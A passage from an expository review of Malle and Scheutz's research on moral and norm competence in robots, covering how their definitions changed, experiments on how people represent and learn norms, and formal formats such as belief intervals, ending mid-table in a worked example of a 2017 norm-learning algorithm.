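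The worry about weapons is harder to answer because nothing in the framework limits where a robot may use its competence. A component that stops a robot from breaking norms will work with a hospital's norms or a combat unit's, depending on which ones its owners put in. The limits came from policy. Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons could not engage targets that a human operator had not selected, even if they lost contact with the operator. But Tucker noted that the Defense Department could change the directive without Congress's approval.

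Military uses appear rarely in the framework itself. In the interview with Stacey, Malle spoke of voices crying from earthquake rubble, a cancer patient who begs for morphine, and a drunk car owner whose child is having a seizure. Scheutz and Malle's main example was a care robot that cannot reach its supervisor for permission to give a patient harmless pain medication. However, the 2015 paper suggests that robots that earned enough trust could monitor and enforce norms in military and police teams, and the Tufts University website lists *AI in the Sky* (2017), in which Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz examined how people judge a machine's decision about a lethal strike.

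### Two definitions from 2014

In the Tufts release, Scheutz gave a rough description of a morally competent agent as one that can "learn, reason with, act upon, and talk about" the legal rules and social conventions that most people accept. This is the closest known early statement to the present division of norm competence. It includes four of the five capacities and omits only the representation of norms, which the others depend on because a robot cannot reason with a convention it has not stored in some form. Scheutz made the remark for the press, however, and gave no argument for dividing competence this way.

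Malle gave Stacey a different list. He said that a morally competent person knows the community's norms, uses them to guide their own behaviour, notices and evaluates other people's violations, and has the vocabulary to discuss violations, for example to justify an act or apologise for it. Scheutz's definition had left out knowledge of norms. Malle's list does not include learning, even though he named the acquisition of norms among his laboratory's research questions. Scheutz did not mention judging others. These differences probably reflect their professions, since Malle had spent years studying blame, while a roboticist has to think about how norms get into the machine.

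The two also published two papers at the same Chicago conference in 2014, and the lists in these do not match either. *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, with Malle as first author, lists four components, while *Think and Do the Right Thing*, with Scheutz as first author, lists five. The five begin with a "moral core" of concepts such as "permissible" and "forbidden" and the words for them, and include emotion as a separate component. The table shows these lists with the later ones.

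| Date | Source | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Bello, slides | moral concepts; moral emotions; moral explanation; moral reasoning and judgment |
| 2014 | Scheutz, in *Teaching robots right from wrong* | learn, reason with, act upon and talk about laws and conventions |
| 2014 | Malle and Scheutz, *Moral Competence in Social Robots* | norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them; moral cognition and affect; decision making and action; communication |
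| 2014 | Scheutz and Malle, *Think and Do the Right Thing* | moral core; assessment, judgment and reasoning; affect; planning and decision making; communication |
| 2015 | Malle and Scheutz, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* | norms; moral vocabulary; moral cognition and affect; decision making and action; communication |
| 2015, published 2017 | Malle and colleagues, *Networks of Social and Moral Norms* | learn, represent, activate and apply norms |
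| January 2019 | Malle and colleagues, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* | represent, learn, activate, update and deploy norms |
| October 2019 | Malle and Scheutz, *Learning How to Behave* | two constituents (norms, moral vocabulary); three activities (judgment, action, communication) |

The lists are of two kinds. Some divide moral competence into what a moral person has and does, including judging and criticising others. The two verb-only lists by Malle and colleagues describe what happens to a norm inside an agent, from learning it to using it. The second kind did not replace the first, since the handbook chapter, with its constituents and activities, came out nine months after the paper on norm competence.

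### Vocabulary becomes a separate element

In the four-component list, moral language was part of the norm system. The 2015 paper made it a separate element, as Malle had done in his own conference paper the year before. Malle and Scheutz explained that people need moral words to represent, teach and reason about norms, and to blame, excuse and forgive. The paper arranges the five elements in a diagram with the prerequisites at the bottom, and describes moral vocabulary as one of the foundations.

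By 2019 moral vocabulary had become less central. According to the handbook chapter, all three moral activities require representations of norms, but a robot needs a moral vocabulary "primarily for moral communication". This makes sense for a machine, which can store a prohibition as a formula without having the word "forbidden". It is less obvious for people, and Malle and Scheutz had said in 2015 that adults use this vocabulary to represent norms. The later view fits the present division, which counts vocabulary as part of talking about norms.

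### Affect disappears from the list

Emotion was part of the early plans. The Navy's call and Bello's slides included it, and Tufts University promised on its website a "robust treatment" of the affective processes behind moral perception, action and communication. Scheutz and Malle wanted robots to model people's emotional responses to violations so that the robots could predict what people would expect and do. Their paper made affect a separate component, whereas the four-component list of 2014 and the five-element list of 2015 combined it with moral cognition in one element. In the handbook chapter, that element was simply "moral judgment".

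The main reason was Malle and Scheutz's view in 2015 that a robot could judge well without emotions of its own. But they also noted that a robot could upset its listeners if it remarked coldly that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face, because people expect a speaker to condemn such an act with appropriate concern or outrage. A robot may therefore need to adjust the intensity of its criticism. Affect thus became part of how a robot expresses its judgments rather than how it makes them.

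This was more a design decision than a finding about people, since psychologists still disagreed about the role of emotion. Scheutz's group also kept studying emotion. In 2015, for example, Jason Wilson and Scheutz published a model of how empathy could shape judgments about trolley problems.

### Learning moves to the front

Neither Bello's four constituents nor the four components of 2014 include learning. The five-element paper includes it in the norm system, as continuous updating. Malle and Scheutz observe in that paper that anyone entering a new culture has to learn its norms from what the locals expect, do and punish. They count the ability to learn new rules among the signs that would convince people that a robot has mastered norms. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms*, from the same year, puts the verb "learn" first in its list of capacities. Four years later, Malle and colleagues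 called acquiring norms the greatest challenge in designing norm-competent agents.

Malle and Scheutz explain in the handbook chapter that human norms form too vast a network for anyone to program them all in advance. Bringsjord had similarly said in 2014 that no finite set of rules could anticipate every scenario, but he concluded that robots needed deeper onboard reasoning. Both conclusions can be right, because they address different problems. Reasoning can help a robot handle an unforeseen combination of norms it already knows, but it can't supply a local norm the robot has never encountered, such as a rule about shoes indoors.

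The project's publications changed in the same direction. The ones from 2014 and 2015 include general frameworks and studies of how people react to robots. For 2017 onward, the Tufts University website lists papers by Vasanth Sarathy, Daniel Kasenberg and others on learning norms in uncertain contexts, inferring norms from behaviour and resolving conflicts between them.

### From moral competence to norm competence

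Scheutz's 2014 definition already covered "societal conventions", so the project was never only about grave moral questions. The 2015 paper on networks has both social and moral norms in its title, and in it Malle and colleagues write of a "norm capacity". In 2019 the name of the competence also lost the word "moral". The change suits the robots the researchers had in mind, since an assistant in a library or a care home will deal with queues and noise far more often than with life-and-death decisions.

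Norm competence covers a wider range of rules than moral competence, but a narrower range of things the agent does with them. Blame, which first drew Bello to Malle's work, is not among the five verbs in the 2019 paper, and communication appears only as one of the demands on a norm-competent agent. The two notions are still compatible, since Malle treats abiding by social and moral norms as the minimum of moral competence in the abstract of a lecture on norms for artificial agents. Grouping social and moral norms together assumes that the mind handles a ban on hitting people and a rule about queuing in much the same way. Malle and colleagues built their model on this assumption but did not test it in the 2019 paper.

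### Where the present five-part division comes from

None of these publications divides norm competence into representing norms, learning them, reasoning with them, acting on them and talking about them. The January 2019 paper uses a different set of five verbs. In that set, "activate" is a step towards reasoning with a norm, "update" is a form of learning, and "deploy" corresponds roughly to acting. It has no verb for talking about norms.

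The present division is therefore a later synthesis. It combines the four abilities in Scheutz's definition with the representation of norms, which comes from Malle's lists and the 2019 paper. It is a fair summary of the collaborators' work and has the advantage of including communication. But it is not based on an experiment that found five separate abilities in people. The published lists have no such experimental basis either. Their authors assembled them from existing research and from what a robot would have to do, and changed the number of parts from one paper to the next.

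### After 2019

The project was meant to end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically when goals and values conflict. When the handbook chapter appeared in October 2019, Malle and Scheutz judged that current robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence". Five years of work had produced a framework, experiments on people and algorithms for particular tasks, but not the general competence that Bello had found lacking in 2013.

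The collaborators went on to separate but related work. At Brown, Malle, Rosen and colleagues kept the term norm competence in their 2020 paper on teaching norms to robots, and in 2021 Malle's group published its experiments on how people represent norms. At Tufts, Arnold and Scheutz questioned in *Extended Norms* (2022) whether a robot could hold complete norms internally. They argued that people and robots might have to negotiate what counts as a normative context, and that parts of a norm might become accessible only through the robot's actions and interactions with others. They have also suggested that people could come to expect robots to sanction violations, which would bring back the judgment of others that the 2019 verbs had left out. By 2026 other groups had begun to study norm learning with language models, among them Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues, whose simulated newcomers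 had to discover a community's rules by watching or taking part.

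## How people represent norms, and the formats proposed for robots

For a robot to represent norms, an engineer has to decide what a stored norm looks like. Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues based their answer on the claim that each person holds norms as distinct items in memory. An item has a type (it prescribes, prohibits or permits something), a context in which it applies, a strength, and a place in a structure that connects it with other norms. "In a library, one must be quiet" would be one item, and "in a library, one may read" another. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from two experiments with pictures and four studies of the words people use for norms.

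### What people list and what they recognise

Sarathy and colleagues give the fullest account of the two experiments in their 2017 paper. In the *generation experiment*, 100 people recruited online looked at four pictures of everyday scenes and had 60 seconds per picture to type every action that came to mind. Some typed actions that one is "allowed" to do there, some typed actions that are "not allowed", and some typed actions that one is "supposed" to do. Each participant saw either a library, cave, beach and boardroom, or a jogging path, restaurant, vegetable harvest and public restroom.

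People agreed well on the most obvious actions and much less on the rest. Reading appeared in 84% of people's lists of what one may do in the library, studying in 68%, sitting and checking out books in 47% each, and using computers, learning and being quiet in 32% each. The popular answers also tended to come early in the lists. Studying had an average position of 1.8, compared with 7.5 for being quiet.

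The researchers then checked whether the seven most common answers for each scene were also in the top seven for any other scene. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* that 95% of the top prescribed actions were unique to one scene, as were 84% of the permitted ones. In the fuller account, 5 of the 56 permitted actions overlapped, which would make 91% unique, so the two papers probably counted repeats differently. The shared actions include walking, which people listed for both the cave and the jogging path.

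In the *detection experiment*, 360 people each saw four of the same pictures. For each picture they considered 14 supplied actions, one at a time, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you permitted to do this here?" Seven of the actions were "local", meaning the top seven for that scene, and seven were "imported" from the top lists of other scenes. In the library, for example, people judged reading and checking out a book, but also eating (from the beach), washing hands (from the restroom) and running (from the jogging path).

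Participants accepted 97.2% of the local actions as permitted, usually in about 1.1 seconds. The first experiment had therefore greatly underestimated agreement. Only 32% of people thought of mentioning computers in the library, but hardly anyone denies that using them is permitted. The rates of 94% down to 21% in the 2019 paper may also underestimate agreement, since most people may accept a norm that only 21% name unprompted. People accepted fewer of the imported actions, 66.1% overall, with 43% in the library and 75% on the jogging path.

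In 2021 Malle and colleagues published results for all three types of norm. The uniqueness figures come from a version of the generation experiment with 119 people and the top ten norms per scene. The other figures appear to come from the same detection experiment. "Accepted" means that people answered yes to the question, which for prohibitions means agreeing that the action was forbidden.

| Type of norm | Top-ten norms unique to one scene | Local actions accepted | Imported actions accepted |
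|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 87.5% | 95% | 51% |
| Permissions | 82.5% | 98% | 65% |
| Prohibitions | 48.8% | 83% | 68% |

The often-quoted figures of 95% and 84% thus leave out prohibitions, for which context made the least difference.

### How much the uniqueness depends on the method

People in the generation experiment mentioned 95% of their prescriptions for only one scene. Malle and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that these prescriptions "applied uniquely to one specific context", which the experiment cannot show. When participants in the detection experiment considered prescriptions from other scenes, they said about half applied. The 2021 paper acknowledges that true context specificity may be lower than the generation task suggested.

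The choice of scenes also matters, because the researchers picked ones that were clearly distinct, such as a cave and a boardroom. Many answers also depend on what a place contains. "Checking out books" is unique to the library mainly because that is where the books are, which reveals little about how people store norms. In the detection experiment, the researchers avoided implausible pairings, such as checking out books in a public restroom. Eight different eating places would be a harder test. Malle and colleagues raise this comparison and argue that even formal and informal restaurants have different norms, but their experiments did not include it.

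A later study from Scheutz's group used much more similar contexts. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) gave 210 people short descriptions of a person making an ambiguous request to a robot, such as "hand me the spatula" in a kitchen with clean and dirty spatulas. The right object depended on the task, since someone cooking presumably wants a clean spatula and someone washing up wants a dirty one. People often chose the object the researchers expected, so a norm can depend on the task as well as the room. But agreement was modest. Depending on the norm, 31% to 65% of answers named only the expected object, although many others named it along with something else. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept only the 51 scenes out of 120 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes.

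Strict coding could also have inflated the share of norms that appeared unique to one scene. In the first analysis, the researchers counted "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions. If people use different words for the same norm in two scenes, this approach would count one shared norm as two unique ones. For the 2021 paper, two coders merged variants such as "be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk", and 87.5% of prescriptions were still unique, so wording is probably not the main explanation. However, the coders merged answers within each scene, and the papers do not describe how the researchers matched norms between scenes, which determines whether a norm counts as unique.

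The groups were also small. With 100 people divided among three questions and two sets of pictures, about 17 answered each question for a given scene. A figure of 32% represents five or six people, and one more or one fewer could move an action into or out of the top seven. An action that ranked eighth in a second scene did not count as a repeat.

The figures for prohibitions may be low because people find it hard to tell local prohibitions from imported ones, as Malle and colleagues think, or because many prohibitions hold in many places. Malle and colleagues cite a standard measure of how well people discriminate between two kinds of item, regardless of how readily they say yes, which was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. But this calculation treats every "yes" to an imported prohibition as a mistake. If running is forbidden in the library, the restaurant and the boardroom,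 people who say so are correct, but their answers still lower the score. The participants' lower acceptance of local prohibitions (83%) does suggest some real difficulty, but the experiment cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

### Whether a list shows how people store norms

Each question in the experiments gave participants a scene and a type of norm, and they supplied or judged an action, so every answer combined a context, a norm type and an action. This format is convenient for a robot's database, but because the questions imposed it, the answers cannot show that people store norms this way.

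People could also have produced their lists without looking up stored norms. Someone shown a library might recall what people usually do there and leave out anything that seems rude. They might apply a general rule, such as not disturbing others, to what they see in the picture. Or they might compare the scene with particular cases they remember, as Sripada and Stich had suggested. Each of these methods would produce different lists for a library and a beach.

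In a larger replication, with 120 people for each type of norm, the researchers also asked some people what came to mind when they saw each picture. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions resembled any of the ten most common associations. People answering the norm questions evidently draw on something more specific than free association, but that could still be knowledge of how a restaurant visit normally goes, from which they work out what they are supposed to do.

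The type of norm also affected the content of the lists. Anything one must do is also something one may do, so the prescriptions could have reappeared among the permissions for the same scene, but 37.5% of the top-ten prescriptions did not. People evidently treat the two questions differently, as one would expect if type is part of how they think about norms.

Other researchers doubt that stored items alone explain how people follow norms. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, note that existing theories rely on very different processes, from reinforcement learning to shared intentionality. If reinforcement learning were enough, a person could keep quiet in libraries because doing so had worked out well before, without storing any rule about it. Arnold and Scheutz raise a related doubt about whether a robot can hold complete norms internally.

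### How strongly a community demands something

The evidence that norms have degrees of strength comes from Malle's four studies of English words. In the first, participants ranked 23 terms by how strongly the actions they describe are prescribed (or prohibited), from most strongly to not at all. Each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.60 on average for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. In the second study, other people rated similar terms from 1 to 10. For the terms used in both studies, the average ratings correlated 0.98 with the average ranks, so the two methods produced nearly the same order.

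In the last study, people imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they were joining. They both ranked the terms and rated, from 1 to 11, how strongly the community wanted its members to do something, or to refrain from it. Malle kept the ten terms that people distinguished most clearly on both tasks:

| Prescriptions | Average rating | Prohibitions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
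| suggested | 5.4 | frowned upon | 4.3 |
| encouraged | 6.3 | objectionable | 5.9 |
| called for | 7.3 | unacceptable | 7.3 |
| expected | 8.9 | barred | 9.5 |
| required | 10.3 | forbidden | 10.6 |

This is good evidence that English speakers understand demand as a matter of degree. Malle argues that the degrees are not just differences in vocabulary, because several words can express the same degree. For instance, people in the second study rated "called for" and "expected" about the same.

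But nobody in these studies rated an actual norm, such as being quiet in a library. People may store a strength with each norm, or they may work it out when asked, perhaps by imagining how others would react to a violation. A more direct test would have people rate particular norms and then check whether the ratings predict how harshly they judge violations. Malle expects they would. He leaves open whether the words are evenly spaced in strength and whether they keep their strength when they describe different kinds of act.

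### Networks and hierarchies

The claim about structure has the least support. In 2019 Malle and colleagues published a network diagram of the prescriptions people had listed for the library, with larger circles for norms that more people mentioned. They reported that the norms for each context clustered together and that people mentioned widely shared norms earlier. From this they inferred that widely shared norms probably form a core, with weaker or less common norms around the edge.

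The order in which people name norms is weak evidence for this. In the 2021 data, the correlation between how early people named a norm and how many of them named it was -0.26. People might also name a norm early because the picture makes it obvious. Malle and colleagues acknowledged that, apart from this correlation, they had no direct evidence of how norms are organised.

They also expected norm networks to have *small-world* properties. In such a network, each item connects to only a few others and most items form tight clusters, but a few steps still connect any two clusters. Networks of word meanings have this form. In the proposed norm network, two norms would be linked if the same context tends to bring both to mind, so a norm that applies in two places would connect two clusters.

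A picture of the library alone could not test this prediction because it contains only one context. The lists from the eight scenes do not support it either. Connecting eight clusters takes at least seven bridges, but in their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues found only five prescriptions that appeared in more than one scene's top ten, each in exactly two scenes. A network built from these lists would have at least three separate pieces. Longer lists would probably supply the missing bridges, since people accepted about half of the imported prescriptions, but would also make the contexts look less distinct.

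The picture experiments provide no data on the flexible hierarchies that Malle and Scheutz described. Participants typed concrete actions, and nobody asked them to connect "be quiet" with a principle such as respect for others. In 2015 Malle and colleagues also only proposed "structured representations" as one of four properties of the human norm system.

### Writing a norm as a formula

In their 2017 format, Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as the conditional C → D(A), which means that if the context C holds, then the action or state A has the deontic status D. D can be O for obligatory, F for forbidden or P for permitted. The quiet rule becomes "if X is in the library, then it is obligatory for X to be quiet".

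They mention that this format follows their own and others' earlier work in logic. They did not derive it from the experiments, though the human data gave a reason to take the context part seriously. Researchers who studied groups of software agents used nearly the same format. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), for example, defines a norm as a deontic type, a condition and an action, and illustrates it with a rule that forbids robots to move into an occupied office.

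By 2019 Malle and colleagues preferred D(A, C), which treats the norm as a relation between an action and a context. They explained only that the "if... then" arrow has "unattractive properties" for reasoning about duties, and cited a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The basic problem is that in standard logic an "if... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So while Ana is at home, "if Ana is in the library, then Ana is obliged to yell" is true, as is every other rule about what she must do in the library.

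Chisholm's example concerns a man who ought to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. If he stays at home, the simple arrow makes the rule about what to do if he goes automatically true, so the rule carries no information, although it is clearly a real rule. A relation between actions and contexts avoids this problem because it can hold or fail to hold whatever context Ana or the man is in. Malle and colleagues gave no rules for drawing conclusions from the new form, so their proposal was more a notation than a finished logic.

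They also doubted that a context is a long list of conditions that must all be met, since a library with no librarian in sight is still a library. They thought it more plausible that the mind adds up many features and settles on the most likely context.

To include strength, they let D take a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. The 2020 paper uses a scale from -1 to +1 instead, which holds the same information, and adds the community and the norm's prevalence to the formula. It represents a robot's norms as a cube of contexts, actions and strengths. Most combinations of context and action are irrelevant and stay empty. Leaving them empty lets a robot distinguish an action that the community permits, which gets a value in the middle of the scale, from one that nobody has considered.

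Malle's ratings do not yet provide the numbers for such a scale. If a designer rescaled them to fit, with 1 on the rating scale as the neutral point, "suggested" would come out at 0.72 and "frowned upon" at 0.34. That calculation assumes equal steps between the words, which Malle left as an open question. It also assumes that prescriptions and prohibitions are two ends of one dimension, but participants in his studies rated one or the other, and he joined the two sets of ratings afterwards.

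### How certain a norm is and how strong it is

The 2017 papers attach a *belief interval* to each norm. It comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower end is the weight of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper end is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. The gap between them is the part that the evidence leaves undecided. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate this with five invented library norms, for which the weights work out as follows:

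| Norm in the library | Interval | Evidence for | Evidence against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permitted | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Talking is obligatory | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Talking is forbidden | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The robot assigns high confidence to quiet being obligatory and fairly high confidence to talking not being obligatory. It cannot determine whether talking is forbidden, because the evidence is mixed. The last interval and the one above it are both 0.3 wide but have different centres, although the papers describe the last one as wider.

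Unlike a single probability, an interval can show how much evidence a robot has about a norm. A robot that has never seen a library would start with an interval of 0 to 1 for every library norm. If it had seen a lot of evenly divided evidence, its interval would be narrow and close to 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either situation.

Sarathy and colleagues also calculated intervals from the answers in the detection experiment, using a program that narrows an interval as observations are added. All participants said reading is permitted in the library, and the interval was 0.63 to 1. Only 42% said the same of talking, for which the interval was 0.27 to 0.64. Both intervals are 0.37 wide. An interval's centre depends on how many people agree, while its width mainly reflects the amount of evidence. There was no data on using computers in the boardroom, so that interval stayed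 at 0 to 1.

This shows that "certainty" is ambiguous. If thousands of visitors answered and 42% still said that talking was permitted, the interval would shrink to a narrow band around 0.42. The robot would then have a precise estimate of how divided the community was, but its formula would read as if the robot were unsure whether the norm held.

The interval does not express how strongly people demand something in either case. A robot could be almost certain that readers in the library are supposed to push in their chairs, and that nobody much minds if they forget. The interval would be close to 1, while the demand on the 0 to 1 scale might be 0.6. The robot might also see one sign that reads "Food strictly forbidden" and a room full of people eating. If the rule is in force, the demand is strong, close to 0 on the scale, but the robot should doubt that it is in force, so its interval should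 be wide. A robot that used the interval to measure importance would give more weight to the chairs than to a serious rule it had only just learned of.

In the 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues mention another kind of interval, placed around the estimate of demand and meant to represent prevalence. This mixes up demand and prevalence, because a robot can know exactly how strongly a community demands something even if many members don't do it. The 2020 formula has a separate value for each, and the robot can be more or less uncertain about either one. For the quiet rule, the robot might put demand between 0.7 and 0.8 on the -1 to +1 scale, but estimate prevalence more loosely, between 0.5 and 0.9.

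### Formats in more recent work

Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, also used Dempster-Shafer theory. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) applied it to what people say about norms, allowing for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers, to infer which norms a population believes in. The theory's usefulness to a separate group suggests that it suits the engineering problem, but is not evidence that people mentally represent such intervals.

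Some newer formats add features missing from the earlier ones. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on learning agents, distinguishes rules about what one must do from rules about what *counts as* what in a given context. A robot needs the second kind to decide whether a whispered "hold on" counts as talking on the phone. The thesis also uses norms that other norms can override. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) moves further from logical formulas by proposing behaviour trees, branching plans that robots and video-game characters use to choose their next action.

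Language models can store a norm as an ordinary sentence. In the simulated communities that Li and colleagues built in 2026, the model wrote its best guess at the hidden norm after each step, along with a number for its confidence. This keeps the norm separate from the confidence, as the 2017 format does. But a single number cannot show whether confidence is low because the model has observed little behaviour or because it has observed conflicting behaviour. The record also does not include how strongly the community demands compliance.

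When a norm is given to a model as a sentence in its instructions, researchers also need to check whether the model uses it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the robot model the house rules as text. A model that behaves well might be following those rules or just doing what is customary in most homes. The researchers therefore reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes and tested whether models that had passed under the original rules also passed under the reversed ones. Abrams and colleagues found that language models had trouble applying norms consistently, even between nearly identical scenes, and especially when a norm was unstated or conflicted with another.

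## How people learn norms, and what a robot would need to learn them

Even with a good format for storing norms, a robot still has to learn which norms to store. Malle and colleagues treat learning a norm as inferring from evidence which deontic type an action has in a context, and estimating the norm's prevalence and normative demand. In their 2019 paper, they sort the evidence into four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. Sripada and Stich had left open which cues start norm acquisition, and this list partly answers that question.

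### Four kinds of evidence

Explicit instructions are the most direct evidence of a norm. Their wording can also indicate the norm's prevalence ("Everybody here is making a donation") and the strength of its demand ("suggested" or "required"). But Malle and colleagues think such instructions are scarce. Communities post few of their laws in public, and people may state norms aloud even less often. Instructions also leave gaps. A visitor who reads "Quiet please" at the library door still has to work out whether the rule covers the lobby and whether a whisper is quiet enough.

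Watching people gives a learner far more material. In a cafeteria, a newcomer can see whether customers clear away their own dishes. But common behaviour is not always a norm. Malle and colleagues describe a warm day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many queue to buy it. Queuing is a norm, but people eat ice cream because they want to. One clue is that people queue in much the same orderly way but vary more in how they eat. This clue is weak, since habits that are not norms, such as walking upright, can be just as uniform.

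An observer learns even less about prohibitions from watching people. If everyone at the beach obeys the rule against taking a stranger's ice cream, the observer sees no one break it. The observer also sees no one ironing shirts, and cannot tell by counting actions alone that theft is forbidden while ironing is merely pointless there.

The consequences of an action help an observer tell norms from desires. People who give up something they want may be following a norm, as when they wait in line for ice cream they would rather have at once. An act that benefits someone else, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. A rare act that visibly harms someone, such as taking another person's ice cream, suggests that the person has broken a prohibition. To use this evidence, an observer has to infer what people want and compare what they did with what they could have done instead. Even then,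 the observer can mistake a voluntary act for one that a norm requires. A woman who gives her ice cream to a crying child gives up something she wants and benefits someone else, but nobody demanded it of her.

Disapproval is a clearer signal. When someone cuts in line and others scold him, he and any onlookers learn that he broke a norm, and the sharpness of the rebuke indicates how strong the norm is. Approval is less informative because people rarely praise one another for doing what a norm requires, such as queuing. They mostly praise people who do more than the norm requires, and they are even less likely to praise someone for refraining from something, as in "good job for not cheating on the test". But disapproval depends on violations, which a learner would seldom see in a very law-abiding community, although Malle and colleagues note that this is where one would most want to train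 a robot.

A prohibition that everyone obeys and nobody mentions is especially hard to learn. Malle and colleagues want robots to ask people about their norms, as travellers do in foreign countries, but a robot would first need some idea of what to ask about.

### What children learn from a game

Malle and colleagues also say that children as young as two or three readily infer norms from other people's behaviour. They cite *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), which reports experiments with made-up games.

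In the first study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds learned the games from an adult. In one game, called "daxing", the player had to push a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult had shown pushing and tipping as equally good options, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

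The researchers distinguished protests in normative language ("No! It does not go like this!") from plain commands ("Take the stick!"). Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping was a mistake than when it was not (t(23) = 3.32, p < 0.01). Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference in normative protests (t(23) = 1.14, p = 0.26). When the researchers also counted commands, the children protested more after mistakes, with no reliable difference between the age groups.

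The follow-up studies tested 24 more children of each age. This time every child learned the game, and Max always did something ordinary with the objects, such as building with the blocks. He first said either that he would dax or that he would rather build. Both age groups protested more when he had said he was joining the game, although the two-year-olds, who played simpler versions, hardly used normative language. This is good evidence that three-year-olds understand that a rule applies within one activity and not outside it, an early form of context specificity.

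The experiments that Malle and colleagues cite are weaker evidence that children learn norms by observation. The adult had named the right action or explained the rules, so the children had received instruction as well as a demonstration. Other experiments suggest that preschool children can also infer arbitrary rules just from watching an adult, so Malle and colleagues may be right about observation, even though the experiments they cite do not establish it.

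Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) later extended the method in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* by tying the game to a place. Familiar objects had their usual use at one location and a special role at another. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) reviewed such studies and concluded that children aged two to three understand the rules of games, including pretend games, as binding on any player.

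Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much protest reveals about early normative understanding. A child who hears Max say he will dax expects to see daxing, and might object simply because he did something else. Children who had helped or corrected Max more often in warm-up tasks also protested more in the games (a correlation of 0.46), so some children who stayed silent may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to speak.

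*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises the more basic objection that the rules defining a game are not social norms. Someone who tips the board is not daxing at all, whereas someone who shouts in a library breaks its norm but is still in the library. On this view, everyday social norms are open to negotiation, and children start to learn them in their first year as a practical skill, by taking part. If so, a robot that only observed would miss much of what children learn from. The objection is strongest against treating the game experiments as a model of all norm learning. It does not undermine the finding that young children treat the same act as right or wrong depending on what the person is supposed to be doing.

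### How often adults put norms into words

Malle and colleagues suggest that people rarely state norms aloud, citing Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*. Cole Wright and Bartsch used archived transcripts of two children talking with adults at home between the ages of two and a half and five. They searched for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean" and identified 1,333 moral conversations. The children tended to take an active part. They talked mostly about other people's behaviour and character, mainly to give or ask for reasons, communicate feelings, and approve or disapprove.

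These findings do not show that instruction is rare. They come from only two children, who differed substantially, and a search for moral words would miss many everyday instructions, such as "wait your turn" or "use your indoor voice". Edwards's records of adults telling children what to do suggest that instruction is common. Perhaps adults often tell a child what to do at a particular moment but seldom state the general rule. If so, a robot that heard "don't throw that" would, like the child, have to work out whether the rule concerns this cup, all cups or throwing indoors.

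Bartsch (2020) argues in *Children's everyday moral conversation speaks to the emergence of obligation* that records of these conversations can complement experiments on how a sense of obligation develops. The records would also help engineers estimate how much spoken guidance a human learner gets, which matters if a robot is supposed to learn with less.

### The 2017 learning algorithm

Sarathy and colleagues published an algorithm in 2017 that learns the belief intervals attached to norms. It works as follows:

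1. The designer picks a context and a deontic type, such as permissions in the library, and lists the candidate actions. Every norm starts with the interval [0, 1].
2. The learner takes one source of evidence, such as a visitor, a librarian or a sign. For each action, it records whether the source endorses the norm (1), rejects it (0) or gives no information.
3. The source gets a weight for its reliability, which includes how reliably the learner can tell what context it is in.
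4. The algorithm sets two further weights that add up to 1: p₁ for the old belief and p₂ for the new observation.
5. It works out what the interval would be given the new observation. A clear yes gives [1, 1] and a clear no gives [0, 0].
6. It averages the old interval with this one, using the two weights, and moves on to the next source.

Each answer x, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, changes the interval from [α, β] to [p₁α + p₂x, p₁β + p₂x]. Suppose p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.2, and the robot asks three library visitors whether eating is permitted. The first two say yes and the third says no.

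| Answer | Lower end | Upper end | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | [0, 1] |
| yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 | [0.2, 1] |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 | [0.36, 1] |
| no | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | [0.288, 0.8] |

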